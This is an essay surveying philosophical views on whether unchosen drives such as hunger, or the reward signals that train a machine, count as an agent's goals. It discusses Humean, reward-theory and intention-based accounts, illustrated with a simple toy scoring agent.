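# Whether an Agent's Low-Level Intrinsic Desires Count as Its Goals

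## What drives, desires and goals are, and why the question arises

An agent is a system that selects actions based on their expected effects. People are agents, and many researchers also count animals and some AI systems. Some parts of an agent produce wants that the agent never chose, such as hunger in an animal or the signal that trains a machine. Philosophers of action, philosophers of biology and AI alignment researchers (who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend) disagree about whether these wants are goals of the whole agent, goals of one of its parts, or not goals at all.

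Hunger shows why it is hard to say whether a drive counts as one of an agent's goals. A person decides what to eat and when, and she may choose to fast for days for her health or religion. But she doesn't choose to have hunger make food attractive, and it does so even when she is fasting. In *Neural Correlates of Appetite and Hunger-Related Evaluative Judgments*, a brain-imaging study, participants rated more dishes as highly attractive when they were hungry than when they were sated.

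*A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* (Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the mechanism in mice. The researchers artificially switched on the AgRP neurons, a group of brain cells that promote feeding, and recorded the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation. This did not raise the overall level of dopamine when no food was present, but it made the dopamine response to food much larger and the response to cocaine smaller. Switching the same neurons off in underfed mice markedly weakened the response to food. The AgRP neurons seem to work by reducing inhibition of the dopamine cells, which received inhibitory signals about half as often after the neurons were activated as they did in control animals. The response to food also depended on experience. It was modest when the mice first encountered a chocolate-flavoured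 pellet and grew once they knew the food. So a built-in want can act on things whose appeal is partly learned, and none of these steps involves a decision by the mouse.

### Desires, drives and adopted goals

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) defines an intrinsic desire as a desire for something at least partly for its own sake, as people desire pleasure or the welfare of their children. An instrumental desire is a desire for something as a means to something else. A hungry person wants to open the fridge to get food, and no longer wants to after learning that it is empty. A desire can be both intrinsic and instrumental. A father may want his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because he would sleep badly otherwise.

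Instrumental desires arise through conscious or unconscious reasoning. Someone who wants one thing, and comes to believe that a second would make it more likely, comes to want the second too. The origin of intrinsic desires is more contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a few may be innate, possibly including the desires for adequate nutrition and hydration, but nobody is born wanting a particular ice-hockey team to win. A drive is a built-in motivational state, and hunger is the standard example. The desire for food that comes with hunger is a low-level intrinsic desire, which even an infant who knows nothing about nutrition has.

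An adopted goal is an outcome that an agent has decided to pursue and can decide to drop, such as having lunch at a particular café or fasting for a week. Carruthers, in *The Will*, follows the philosopher Michael Bratman in observing that intentions tend to sustain themselves, since a person who has formed one tends to stop considering the alternatives and resists temptation to some degree. A person does not decide to be hungry, however, and cannot stop being hungry by changing her mind. She can eat or leave the hunger unsatisfied. If she is fasting, she may also have what Harry Frankfurt called a second-order desire, a desire about her own desires, in this case the desire not to act on her hunger. She will still be hungry even if she acts on that desire and does not eat.

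In everyday English, "want" can describe both hunger and the decision to eat. Carruthers argues in *Explaining our Actions* (2025) that this ordinary notion of desire conflates two very different kinds of mental state. An affective desire is a representation of some action or outcome with pleasure built into it, while a goal or intention is the result of decision-making. In *Pleasure and Desire* (2025), he explains the difference as one of "direction of fit". A belief has to match the world and is mistaken if it doesn't, whereas a command requires the world to change to match it. Philosophers usually group desires with commands, but Carruthers groups affective desires with beliefs. On his account, they represent how valuable an option is, correctly or incorrectly, and feed that estimate into the decision, which produces an intention that works like a command.

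Carruthers grants that a desire also includes an automatic urge to move, which does have the direction of fit of a command. But he says this urge enters deliberation only indirectly, through the effort and unpleasantness of holding it back. If he is right, a pang of hunger and a decision to eat differ in kind, not merely in strength. That would still leave open whether only the decision counts as a goal. A philosopher could accept his whole psychological account and still insist that what hunger makes attractive is thereby one of the person's most basic ends.

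### A toy agent

A simple artificial agent makes the choice easier to see. It has two subsystems, a subsystem being a part of an agent with its own inputs, outputs and job. The scoring part takes in a plan and the current level of hunger, and gives out a number by a fixed rule:

score = (hunger × food) + (2 × novelty)

The planner passes each available plan to the scoring part and adopts the one with the highest score. The two available plans are exploring, which would bring 3 units of novelty and no food, and eating, which would bring 2 units of food and no novelty.

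| Plan | Score at hunger 1 | Score at hunger 3 | Score at hunger 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Eating | 2 | 6 | 12 |

At hunger 1, exploring scores 6 and eating scores 2, so the agent explores. At hunger 6, eating scores 12 and exploring still scores 6, so it eats. The agent's adopted goal has changed, but its scoring rule has not, and the planner cannot alter that rule. The agent could even choose not to eat at hunger 6 if a plan with no food offered 7 units of novelty. That plan would score 14 and beat eating, although the rule would still count each unit of food as 6 points.

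The agent's goal could be whatever the planner has adopted, in which case the agent had one goal in the morning and another by noon. It could be food and novelty, the two things the rule counts, in which case the agent has had the same goals all along and only its circumstances have changed. It could also be the high score itself, since every plan the agent adopts has one. Or the rule might contain no goal, only the procedure by which the agent arrives at goals. The arithmetic is the same on every reading, so further calculation can't show which one is right.

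The toy agent's hunger multiplies food, so its hunger term is zero when no food is on offer, however hungry the agent is. This roughly matches what Bacharach and colleagues found when they activated the AgRP hunger neurons in mice with no food present. But the mice responded less to cocaine when these neurons were active, whereas the toy agent values novelty at 2 per unit whether it is hungry or full.

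### Persistence and plasticity

One way to find the owner of a goal is to ask which systems are goal-directed. In the mid-twentieth century, several philosophers drew on cybernetics (the study of self-regulating systems) to try to answer this without mentioning minds. Ernest Nagel defended the approach in *Goal-directed processes in biology* (1977), where he looked for two marks of goal-directedness, persistence and plasticity.

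Persistence is the tendency of a system to get back on course after a disturbance. Plasticity is its ability to reach the same endpoint from different starting points or by different routes. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, illustrate both with a homing torpedo. If the noise of passing whales draws it off course, it turns back towards the target ship once the distraction has gone, and it can find the ship whether it is launched from the south or the west. A bacterium swimming towards sugar behaves similarly, as does a student who stops to greet a friend and then walks on to her lecture. Lee and McShea treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. They score persistence by how much more often than chance a thing moves towards the goal, and plasticity by how much its path lengthens when it starts further away.

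Nagel's own example was the regulation of water in the blood. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* describes how the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, which keeps the concentration near 90%. When a mammal drinks or sweats, the rates of both processes change in ways that bring the concentration back. The system is persistent, because it corrects for disturbances, and plastic, because it can reach 90% from above or below. Yet nobody would call blood that is 90% water a goal of the person, and most people have never heard of the figure. If there is a goal here, it belongs to the kidneys and muscles working together, or to the process they carry out.

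The toy agent can produce an endpoint of the same sort. Suppose that eating lowers its hunger and exploring raises it. The agent explores when its hunger is below 3 and eats when it is above 3, so its hunger hovers around 3. If someone fed it or starved it for a while, its hunger would return to that level. By the marks of persistence and plasticity, this is a goal-directed system with hunger 3 as its endpoint. But the planner never adopted that endpoint, and the scoring rule does not include it. It results from the planner and the scoring rule operating together in an environment where food reduces hunger. The two marks can therefore identify an endpoint that is neither a drive nor an adopted goal.

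They also count too many things as goal-directed. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom from any side and after any nudge, and a pendulum returns to its resting point in the same way. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that independent variables govern the system. Bedau considers several versions of this requirement and finds a counterexample to each. If any two independent variables are enough, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, because temperature changes the band's length and is independent of gravity. If the system needs two independent forces that restore it to its endpoint, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath qualifies. Nagel later proposed that the balance between disturbing and restoring forces must come from the system's own organisation, not merely from the laws of nature. The marble meets that condition too, since breaking the bowl destroys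 the balance. Bedau argues that the whole approach fails because it tries to do without any notion of value.

The objection is a good one against defining goal-directedness by persistence and plasticity, but they remain useful as symptoms of it, and most of the later debate still refers to them. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, goes further than Bedau and doubts that the processes usually listed as goal-directed have enough in common to form a natural kind. Psychologists who study animals mean something narrower by "goal-directed", and one of them, Dickinson, has proposed experimental tests for it.

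Okasha also makes a point about language that bears directly on hunger. He uses "goal attribution" for statements of the form "the goal of x is y", where x is usually a behaviour or a process and sometimes a whole organism. If x is something the organism does, we can generally restate the claim with the organism as the subject. For example, the goal of the swallow's migration is to reach a warmer climate, and that is also the swallow's goal in flying south. If x is an internal process, the restatement fails, which is why the 90% does not become the person's goal.

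Hunger is hard to classify with this test because it involves both something a person does and something that happens inside her. She eats, and we readily call the goal of eating hers. Hunger also makes food more attractive to her, but that happens inside her, more like the work of the kidneys. In the toy agent, the planner's choice to eat looks like something the agent does, and the multiplication by hunger looks like something that happens inside it. Whether hunger's object is the person's goal seems to depend on which of the two one has in mind, and the observation about language does not explain why the line should be drawn between them.

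### Goals and functions

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing goals with functions. The function of a trait or part is the effect for which natural selection or a designer produced it. Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, distinguishes a function from a mere effect using the example of the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a throbbing sound. On what he calls the etiological view, pumping is the heart's function because past pumping, unlike the sound, explains why there are hearts today. On a rival view, pumping is the function because it contributes to something important that the body does, whatever its history. On both views, a function sets a standard that a part can fail to meet. A diseased kidney that no longer filters blood still has filtering as its function.

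Many things have a function but could not have a goal. Okasha points out that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. A behaviour can have both, and they can differ. The philosopher Larry Wright argued this in 1973 using the example of freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. Experiments with artificial lights could show that the goal of this behaviour is to keep the light around them fairly constant. Wright took its function to be keeping their oxygen supply constant, since oxygen varies with sunlight.

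Okasha corrects the plankton example and accepts only part of what Wright concluded from it. The plankton respond mainly to light, but the advantage they gain is probably something correlated with light, such as avoiding predators. A behaviour's function can therefore be a correlate of its goal. Wright also claimed that the function could be a later consequence of the goal, and Okasha disagrees. If reaching a goal has a further consequence that helps the animal survive, then reaching the goal also helps it survive. Either could be called the function, and the choice is partly a convention about which step in the causal chain to pick.

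Hunger belongs to such a chain. It leads to eating, which supplies energy, which keeps the animal alive. By Okasha's reasoning, getting food is as good a candidate for the function of hunger as staying alive is. But even if hunger is for getting food, it takes a further argument to show that food is the hungry person's goal. The two claims are easy to confuse because they involve the same outcome. A hunger striker, for example, has decided not to eat, though her hunger has the same function as before and may be performing it well by making food hard to ignore. Anyone who thinks food is still among her goals must point to something other than the function of her hunger, such as the fact that she still wants food.

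The same holds for things people build. If an engineer added the hunger term to keep the toy agent's battery charged, then that is the term's function, even though the rule counts units of food and has no entry for the battery.

The question matters in practice for machine learning. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues call goal-directedness a critical element of many concerns about harm from AI. Designers often train a system with a reward function, a rule that scores what happens to the system and so drives its learning. The system does not choose this rule, just as an animal does not choose hunger. Training with the rule does not settle whether the system has the reward, or whatever the rule scores, as its goal.

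There are five main views of what such unchosen wants are:

- An agent's intrinsic desires are its most basic goals, whether or not it chose them, and its other goals serve them.
- An agent's goals are the outcomes that it has decided to pursue, and a drive such as hunger is one of the things that influence the decision.
- A drive is a goal of the agent only if it belongs to the agent as a whole, and is otherwise at most a goal of the subsystem that produces it.
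- Drives and reward signals shape the goals that an agent comes to have, without being goals themselves.
- Whether a drive counts as a goal depends on the level of description, meaning the choice of which system, the whole or one of its parts, to treat as the unit whose behaviour needs explaining.

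## The view that intrinsic desires are an agent's basic goals

A woman who decides to have lunch at a certain café has adopted a goal, but she will drop it if she hears that the kitchen has closed, because she chose the café only as a way to eat. Humeans, philosophers who follow David Hume, generalise from such cases and hold that a desire motivates everything a person decides to do. If they are right, it is natural to say that her most basic goals are the desires that don't serve any further desire, such as the desire for food that comes with hunger. Her adopted goals would then have a point only because they serve such desires.

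The way we criticise people supports this. Michael Smith's *Reason and Desire* (1988) describes a man who wants to buy a Picasso and believes the painting in front of him is one, yet has no desire to buy it. The man is irrational even if all his beliefs are true, because he wants an end and doesn't want what he takes to be the means. But other desires can rule a means out, so someone who wants money is not irrational for having no desire to kill his wife for the insurance.

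Smith has also defended the stronger claim that an instrumental desire is at least partly made up of the desire and the belief that explain it. Cox (2020) calls this constitutivism in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*. If this is right, wanting to go to the café partly consists in wanting to eat and believing that the café serves food.

### The regress argument

The general argument for putting intrinsic desires at the bottom is a regress:

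1. A person who adopts a goal by deliberating adopts it for the sake of something else. The woman goes to the café in order to eat.
2. She may have adopted that further end for the sake of another, and that one for the sake of yet another.
3. The chain cannot go on forever, since nobody has infinitely many ends.
4. It cannot go round in a circle either. If someone exercised only to stay healthy, and wanted to stay healthy only in order to exercise, neither would have a point.
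5. So the chain stops at something that she wants for its own sake, which is an intrinsic desire.

She might still have chosen the last want in the chain by reasoning her way to it. Neil Sinhababu responds with a principle he calls "Desire Out? Desire In!", according to which reasoning can change a person's desires only if one of its premises is a desire. Reasoning therefore cannot produce a person's first desires, and any desire it produces later depends on an earlier one.

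Rationalists reject the principle. In *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do*, May (2013) states the dispute using Thomas Nagel's distinction between motivated and unmotivated desires. A motivated desire is one that the person's other attitudes make sense of, such as wanting a painkiller because one wants to get rid of a headache. An unmotivated desire, such as a sudden urge to touch someone's elbow, simply arises. Humeans say that all ultimate desires, the ones that serve no further desire, are unmotivated, while rationalists such as May say that beliefs motivate some of them.

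May's main example is a student called Roberta, adapted from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. She sees a film about the plight of textile workers, comes to believe that she has a moral obligation to help, and gives a few hours a week to promoting a boycott. If asked why, she may have nothing to cite beyond her belief that she ought to. Sinhababu replies that she must already have wanted other people not to suffer, and that her shock and dismay at the film are evidence of this. May answers that we can stipulate a case in which the moral belief produces the desire to help. A Humean must then say that she already wanted to do whatever is right, which nothing in the story requires.

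Stipulating such a case does not show that human psychology allows it, and May accepts that the dispute is partly empirical. If he is right, Roberta's desire to help is an ultimate desire motivated by a belief. A Humean would say that it is instrumental and serves a prior desire, such as the desire to do whatever is right. Smith takes a position between the two, holding that a belief could explain why a rational person comes to have a desire but could not be her motive for having it. Hunger is an unmotivated desire on all of these accounts, so the dispute makes little difference to its place in the chain.

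A more serious limitation is that the regress argument applies to hunger only when a person has adopted some goal for the sake of eating, because it starts from an adopted goal and works back to the desire that the goal serves. A hunger striker has adopted no such goal, so the argument gives no reason to affirm or deny that food is among her goals.

Writers on AI safety draw a matching distinction between terminal goals, which a system pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues as means. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) describe a similar hierarchy, in which lower-level goals serve higher-level ones. They define a goal as a desired state of the world or a set of such states, which would cover the object of hunger. But they also hold that anyone in control must be able to set and reset goals, and nobody can reset hunger by deciding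 to. A goal can be terminal whether or not anyone chose it.

### Direction of fit

The regress argument depends on the assumption that the want at the end of the chain is a goal. *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (Smith 1987) gives a separate argument linking goals to desires, based on the difference in direction of fit between beliefs and commands. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated this difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases differ from his list, the mistake is in his shopping, but if they differ from the detective's record, the mistake is in the record.

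In Smith's restatement, a motive is a psychological state that embodies having a goal. Someone whose goal does not match the world has grounds for changing the world, whereas someone whose belief does not match the world has grounds for changing the belief. A belief therefore cannot embody a goal, and Smith thinks it plausible that only desires have the direction of fit that a goal requires. It follows that anyone who has a goal has a desire.

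In 1994 Smith gave a more exact account of direction of fit, based on what beliefs and desires tend to do. Suppose a hungry man believes there is food in the fridge and then sees that there is none. His belief tends to disappear, but his desire for food tends to persist and disposes him to go to the shop. On this account, the desire that comes with hunger has the right direction of fit to be a goal, although Carruthers denies that affective desires have that direction of fit.

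*Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp 2001) argues that this account cannot define belief and desire. Smith says that a belief tends to give way to a perception with the opposite content. If perceiving that the road is wet includes believing that it is wet, he has used the notion of belief to explain what belief is. If it means only that the road looks wet, the claim is false, because an experienced driver who sees apparent puddles on a hot, dry road has no tendency to stop believing that it is dry. Some desires also vanish when, on Smith's account, they should persist. Sobel and Copp describe a fair-weather fan who wants a football team to win until she sees that it is losing, and then supports another.

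These cases count against using direction of fit as a definition, but hunger is not a borderline case, since it persists even when the fridge is empty. The view has a greater, logical problem because Smith's argument concludes that every goal involves a desire, whereas the view needs every intrinsic desire to be a goal. People can wish they had never been born, and the world fails to match that wish too, but nobody could have it as a goal.

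The word "desire" is also very broad here. Philosophers often use it for any state that motivates, as PhilPapers' guide *Desire and Motivation* explains. A decision to fast is a desire in that sense, since the person who makes it tries to bring the world into line with it. Smith's argument therefore applies to the decision as well as to the hunger, and gives no reason to treat the hunger as more basic. The essay *Moral Motivation* similarly objects that if "desire" covers everything that can lead to intentional action, the claim that all such action comes from desire is trivially true. In *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), Philip Pettit complained that Smith had missed the central issue between the two sides and had not settled it in the Humeans' favour.

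### The reward theory of desire

A narrower account of desire would help to show what hunger has that a mere decision lacks. Arpaly and Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire*, treat intrinsic desire as a natural kind, a category that helps scientists explain and predict things. They start with the effects we associate with desire, such as action, pleasure and attention, and ask what in the brain causes them. Their answer is the reward system, which in humans and other mammals they identify with a circuit that includes dopamine-releasing cells in the midbrain.

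Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, sets out the theory in detail. To desire something intrinsically is to constitute it as a reward, where a reward is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. The reward system stores a value for each kind of thing that the animal has encountered. It uses these values, together with what the animal perceives, to compute how much reward is coming. It also computes how much reward the animal is actually receiving, for which it draws on signals from inside the body as well. The difference between the two amounts drives the learning:

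error = reward received − reward expected

The toy agent from the previous section illustrates this if we let it learn. At hunger 3, it expects eating to bring 2 units of food, which its rule scores as 6. But the meal contains 3 units, which score 9. The error is 9 − 6 = 3. Because the error is positive, the agent raises its stored value for eating and becomes more likely to eat in future. If the meal had contained 1 unit, the error would have been 3 − 6 = −3 and the stored value would have fallen.

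For Schroeder, a desire is a lasting feature of how the reward system is organised, which ensures that a representation of the desired thing, if it occurs, will contribute to a reward signal. The desire is not the momentary learning signal, because people still desire things while asleep. Pober compares a desire to a light bulb connected to a switch, because the bulb is there whether or not anyone has turned it on.

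The object of a desire depends on what sets off the learning. In Arpaly and Schroeder's example, Juan, an inexperienced dancer, matches his partner's movement with a step backward, she smiles, and his brain releases a positive learning signal. On their theory, he wanted her to smile. But the smile may count as a reward only because of what it signifies, such as her approval. In that case, his intrinsic desire is for approval, and they call his desire for the smile a realizer desire, a desire for something that would be an instance of what he wants intrinsically.

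On this theory, the desire for food is intrinsic if food is itself a reward in this technical sense and not just a sign of some other reward. The reward could instead be the taste, the feeling of fullness, or nourishment. One could find out by separating these, for example by giving a hungry person a sweet drink with no calories and observing whether learning depends on the taste or the calories. Hunger as a bodily state seems to have a different role from the desire. It is one of the internal signals that affect how much reward food brings, while the desire is the lasting connection between food and learning.

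The theory also gives a reason to say that the hunger striker still wants food. Her brain would presumably treat a mouthful of bread as a reward, even though she has decided not to eat. This is a fact about her present state, whatever her hunger evolved to do, so citing it does not mistake the function of her hunger for a goal.

Pober accepts the general approach but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder have picked the wrong part of the reward system. They identify desire with what the system treats as a reward when it arrives, whereas he identifies it with what the system predicts will be rewarding. In his example, Marge has never eaten frog legs and finds the thought of them disgusting, but she tries them to avoid upsetting her host and loves the taste. On the original theory, she seems to have had an intrinsic desire for that taste all along, because her brain was already disposed to treat it as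 a reward. On Pober's theory, she acquires the desire when her brain comes to expect the reward.

The difference matters most in addiction. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that an addict's reward system persistently predicts more reward from the drug than the drug delivers. They consider this a fault in the predictions, so the addict's behaviour does not come from an intrinsic desire. Pober places desires in the predictions, so on his theory the behaviour does come from one. If intrinsic desires are basic goals, the two theories disagree about whether getting the drug is one of the addict's goals, to the extent that the faulty prediction drives the addict to get it. Pober also notes that some neuroscientists question whether the brain circuits Schroeder identified compute reward at all, although he considers the general model of learning from prediction errors safe.

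### Itches and urges

One objection to the view is that it makes every itch and urge count as a goal. The simplest theory of desire has this problem, because it says that to desire something is just to be disposed to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on this theory, a woman with a tendency to stutter desires to stutter. The usual remedy is to say that someone who desires a thing is disposed to do whatever she *believes* will bring it about. The woman does not look for ways to stutter, so on the revised theory she does not desire to stutter.

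Warren Quinn's Radioman case still applies after this change. Radioman turns on any radio that is off. He gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it, but he will do whatever he believes will turn the radio on. Arpaly and Schroeder can say that he has no desire to turn on radios, since a disposition to act is not enough to make something a reward. Sinhababu (2005), in *What desire is*, also excludes Radioman, but on the grounds that a desire must both lead to action and affect how the person feels, for example by giving her pleasure when she comes to think she is more likely to get what she wants.

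These replies apply to urges that involve no reward or pleasure, but not to an ordinary itch. Relief from an itch is pleasant and people quickly learn what brings it, so on either account they desire the relief. Pober raises a similar worry about a modified Radioman, whose reward system responds in the right way when he turns on a radio but who is otherwise unchanged.

Another option is to deny that primitive urges are desires. Alex Gregory argues that to desire to do something is to believe that one has a reason to do it, and he calls states that do not respond to reasons mere compulsions or drives. Shaw (2021), in *Desire and What It's Rational to Do*, replies with the example of Tom, who is drawn to a cake by its chocolate coating. A scientist alters Tom so that touching chocolate will cause him pain and cancel any pleasure. Tom believes this and concludes that the coating now counts against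 eating the cake, yet he still feels inclined to eat it. Shaw thinks it would be special pleading to deny that this inclination is a desire merely because it resists Tom's judgement.

Shaw adds that Gregory's theory requires too much thought. A small child's desire for ice cream helps make sense of her choosing it, even if she cannot yet think about reasons. For Shaw, the same is true of hunger and thirst, which arise without a decision but can make it rational to eat or drink as long as nothing weightier counts against it. Shaw explains this by the biological function of these desires, which is to make us responsive to reasons for action.

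Shaw's argument shows that hunger is more than a push from inside. A person who eats because she is hungry acts intelligibly, even if she has no further purpose. But it does not follow that everything she desires is one of her goals. A defender of the view can say that desires vary in strength and that relief from an itch is a very small goal. That sounds strange but is not a serious problem for the view. It is harder to accept that eating the cake is one of Tom's goals when he no longer sees any reason to eat it, or that the hunger striker is working against one of her most basic goals. Both plainly have the desire, but defenders of the view need a further argument for calling it a goal.

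### Learning without aiming

The reward theory also faces an objection, because a state that drives learning need not aim at anything. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on *In Praise of Desire*, Arpaly and Schroeder hold that neither a push to act nor a feeling of pleasure is essential to desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on this view, a creature that could neither move nor feel could still desire sunny days, as long as it used representations of sunny days to drive the right kind of learning. Most people would hesitate to call this a desire, and would be even less willing to call sunshine the creature's goal.

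Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that they are not analysing the everyday concept. If desires are a natural kind, investigation may show that they could exist without the effects by which we normally recognise them. They describe intrinsic desires as brain states that "contingently but commonly" cause impulses to act and affect feeling, attention and learning. In humans, these desires are closely connected with action. Schroeder cites evidence that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, help compute reward and produce movement, and that other parts of the reward system send signals to areas that initiate action.

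The reply is a reasonable defence of a theory of desire, but it gives less support to the view that desires are goals, because it separates the two main arguments for that view. Smith links goals with desires by treating a desire as a state that disposes a person to change the world. Arpaly and Schroeder define desire in terms of learning and hold that a desire could exist without influencing action. Their theory can identify the desire in hunger, but Smith's argument applies to that desire only because, in creatures like us, it also leads to action. The view is therefore most convincing for drives that both shape learning and lead to action. A built-in signal that changed what an agent learned without helping to steer it towards anything would have a weak claim to be one of its goals.

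### The verdict on the toy agent

On this view, the toy agent's basic goals are food and novelty. It explores for the sake of novelty and eats for the sake of food, and nothing else in its scoring rule explains why either counts. When its hunger rises from 1 to 6 and it switches from exploring to eating, it changes only its means. If it passes up food at hunger 6 for a plan with 7 units of novelty, food is still one of its goals, but the novelty outweighs it.

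The score measures how well a plan provides food and novelty, and a higher score is not a further thing that the agent seeks. Suppose that the planner could alter the scoring part so that every later plan scored 100. Making that change would bring no food and no novelty, so the present rule would score it 0 at every level of hunger. The agent would always prefer exploring, which scores 6. This suggests that a high score is not the agent's one basic goal, though a philosopher who thinks that people ultimately desire only pleasure might say that it is.

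On this view, food can remain one of the agent's goals after a full meal, even though the rule gives food no weight at hunger 0. The desire for food can count as a standing desire, like a sleeping person's desire to see her children, because the rule will give food weight again once the agent is hungry.

Under the reward theory, by contrast, the agent as first described strictly has no intrinsic desires, because its scoring rule directs its choices but it doesn't learn from the rule. If it learns from the difference between the reward it expects and the reward it receives, as in the example of the larger meal, then it desires food and novelty. Both versions of the agent could have exactly the same rule and make the same choice between the original two plans at hunger 1.

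## The view that goals are what an agent decides to pursue

On a second view, an agent's goals are the outcomes it has decided to pursue. A hunger striker's goal is then to fast, and her hunger is a strong desire that makes this goal hard to reach. Hunger influences her decision, much as her beliefs about the strike's chances do, but it is not itself a goal. If intrinsic desires were basic goals, she would instead be working against one of her own basic goals each day of the strike, which is a more complicated description.

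Some psychologists divide motivation in a similar way. In *A new perspective on the attitude-behavior relation*, Kruglanski, Baldner and colleagues argue that liking an outcome is not enough to make a person act. The liking must first become a desire, which happens only if she likes a possible future state more than her present one, and the desire must then become a goal. The hunger striker likes the thought of having eaten far better than her present state, so she desires to eat, but she has not made eating a goal.

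### What a decision adds

A decision produces an intention. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman asks why people form intentions about the future when they could wait and decide at the time. His first reason is that deliberation takes time and effort, so people often need to deliberate before the time comes to act. His second is that people need to fit their own activities together and coordinate them with other people's.

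His example is an intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The intention settles whether he will go, but to carry it out he must at some point decide how to get to the airport. Together with his other plans, the intention also rules out some options. He could take a limousine in the afternoon, but he intends to meet an old friend then, so he doesn't consider it further. That leaves a taxi or a bus after the meeting, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost. When the time comes, the intention normally controls what he does, and until then he tends not to reconsider whether to go.

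The hunger striker's fast fits this description, but food does not. She works out how to get through the evening, and she turns down a dinner invitation because it conflicts with her fast. Her hunger makes food attractive, but it doesn't lead her to work out how to get a meal or to turn down a meeting that would make her miss a meal, because it doesn't settle whether she will eat.

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, adds that intentions have to be consistent in a way that desires do not. He can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, even if he knows he can't do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend both. He also points out that people sometimes settle on one of several equally attractive options. Someone who has picked one of two equally good cafés may be on her way there without wanting it more than the other. Her desires alone do not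 determine which café she has settled on, which is a good reason to treat intentions as separate states.

Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, defends the theory that an intention is a desire paired with a belief, against critics who say that it cannot explain basic facts about intention. If he is right, an adopted goal is a kind of desire rather than something separate. The hunger striker's desire for food could still differ from her intention to fast, because not every desire comes with a suitable belief. But he would need to find some difference between the woman's beliefs or desires about the café she chose and those about the one she didn't.

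Another of Bratman's examples challenges the idea that goals are just intentions. He imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and steering a missile towards a target in each. The machines will shut down if he is about to hit both targets, so he knows he can hit only one. Both games are difficult, so he sensibly tries to hit each one. If he hits target 1 by skill, he hits it intentionally. But Bratman argues that he did not intend to hit it. He was trying equally hard to hit target 2, so he would have had to intend to hit that too, and it would be irrational to intend both when he knows he can't hit both.

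He seems to have had two goals, one for each hand. The view can allow for this, because he decided to pursue each outcome even though he hadn't settled on bringing either about. If so, a person's goals can conflict without the person being irrational. The conflict between the hunger striker's hunger and her fast therefore does not prove that food is not one of her goals. Better evidence is that she has not decided to pursue it.

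### Carruthers's two kinds of desire

Bratman's account is about intention and leaves open whether a drive could be a goal of some other kind. Carruthers (2025) is more explicit. In *Decision-Making and Goals*, he treats goals, like intentions, as products of decision-making. He objects that the everyday notion of desire lumps both together with affective desires. But in a short post about the book, *Peter Carruthers's "Explaining our Actions"* (2025), he credits common sense with recognising intentions and goals as a separate category.

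Carruthers describes how an affective desire arises when someone thinks about what to do. A woman choosing lunch imagines having soup. Parts of her brain that assess value respond to the imagined soup with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, and this response becomes part of how she represents the soup. If the response is pleasure, she desires the soup. The same process can occur when she imagines having a sandwich. Her decision depends on the expected value of each option and results in an intention to have one of them. The intention contains no pleasure or displeasure.

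Carruthers's claim about direction of fit depends on his theory that pleasure represents adaptive value, which is roughly how much something contributes to an organism's survival and reproduction. People don't experience pleasure as information about adaptive value. They find some things more pleasant than others. But because pleasure represents value, it can be inaccurate. If the soup has gone off and still smells delicious, the woman's desire represents it as better than it is, and the desire is mistaken in the way that a belief can be. Her intention to have the soup may be unwise, but it can't be inaccurate. She fulfils it by changing the world, which is why Carruthers says that only the intention has world-to-mind fit, the direction of fit of a command.

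Many philosophers instead explain pleasure in terms of wanting, as an experience that a person wants to have or continue. If they were right, a desire that included pleasure would also include wanting, and Carruthers's contrast would be lost. He replies that someone who finishes a tedious task takes pleasure in completing it but rarely wants to continue it or start another.

A closer rival to Carruthers's theory holds that the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience is a kind of command, such as "more of this!" or "less of this!". Carruthers discusses this proposal in *On Valence* and argues that pleasantness and unpleasantness represent value instead. The dispute matters here because, on the command theory, an affective desire would have much the same direction of fit as an intention. It is also hard to settle. Patrick Butlin writes in the PhilPeople abstract of his paper *Directive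 Content* that we do not know what makes a mental representation an instruction to do something rather than a description of doing it as valuable.

Carruthers makes an exception for the automatic urge to move, which he grants has world-to-mind fit. This exception weakens the argument from direction of fit more than he acknowledges. Someone who sees a cake may begin to reach for it before she has considered whether to have any. If world-to-mind fit were enough to make something a goal, her urge to reach for the cake would be a goal even if it played no part in a decision. To exclude it, a defender of the view has to say that she never settled on reaching for the cake. That is reasonable, but it relies on Bratman's account of what a decision does, and the argument from direction of fit then adds little.

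### Butlin on hunger and desire

Carruthers's affective desires include the desire for food that comes with hunger and a craving for a particular dish. Butlin (2017), in *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, makes a further distinction between desires and basic drives such as the drive for food. On his theory of desire, which is based on psychology and neuroscience, hunger is not a desire.

Butlin contrasts his theory with Schroeder's. Matthen, in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, explains that Schroeder regards hunger as a short-lived desire derived from a standing desire to keep the body's energy level steady, which he attributes to the brain's hypothalamus. Butlin thinks a theory should separate drives from desires more sharply. He argues partly from experiments on incentive learning, in which an animal learns how valuable a food is by eating it while hungry. He thinks these experiments show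 that drives and desires influence action differently. As Matthen summarises the argument, hunger has a more indirect role than a desire because it changes what the animal finds rewarding.

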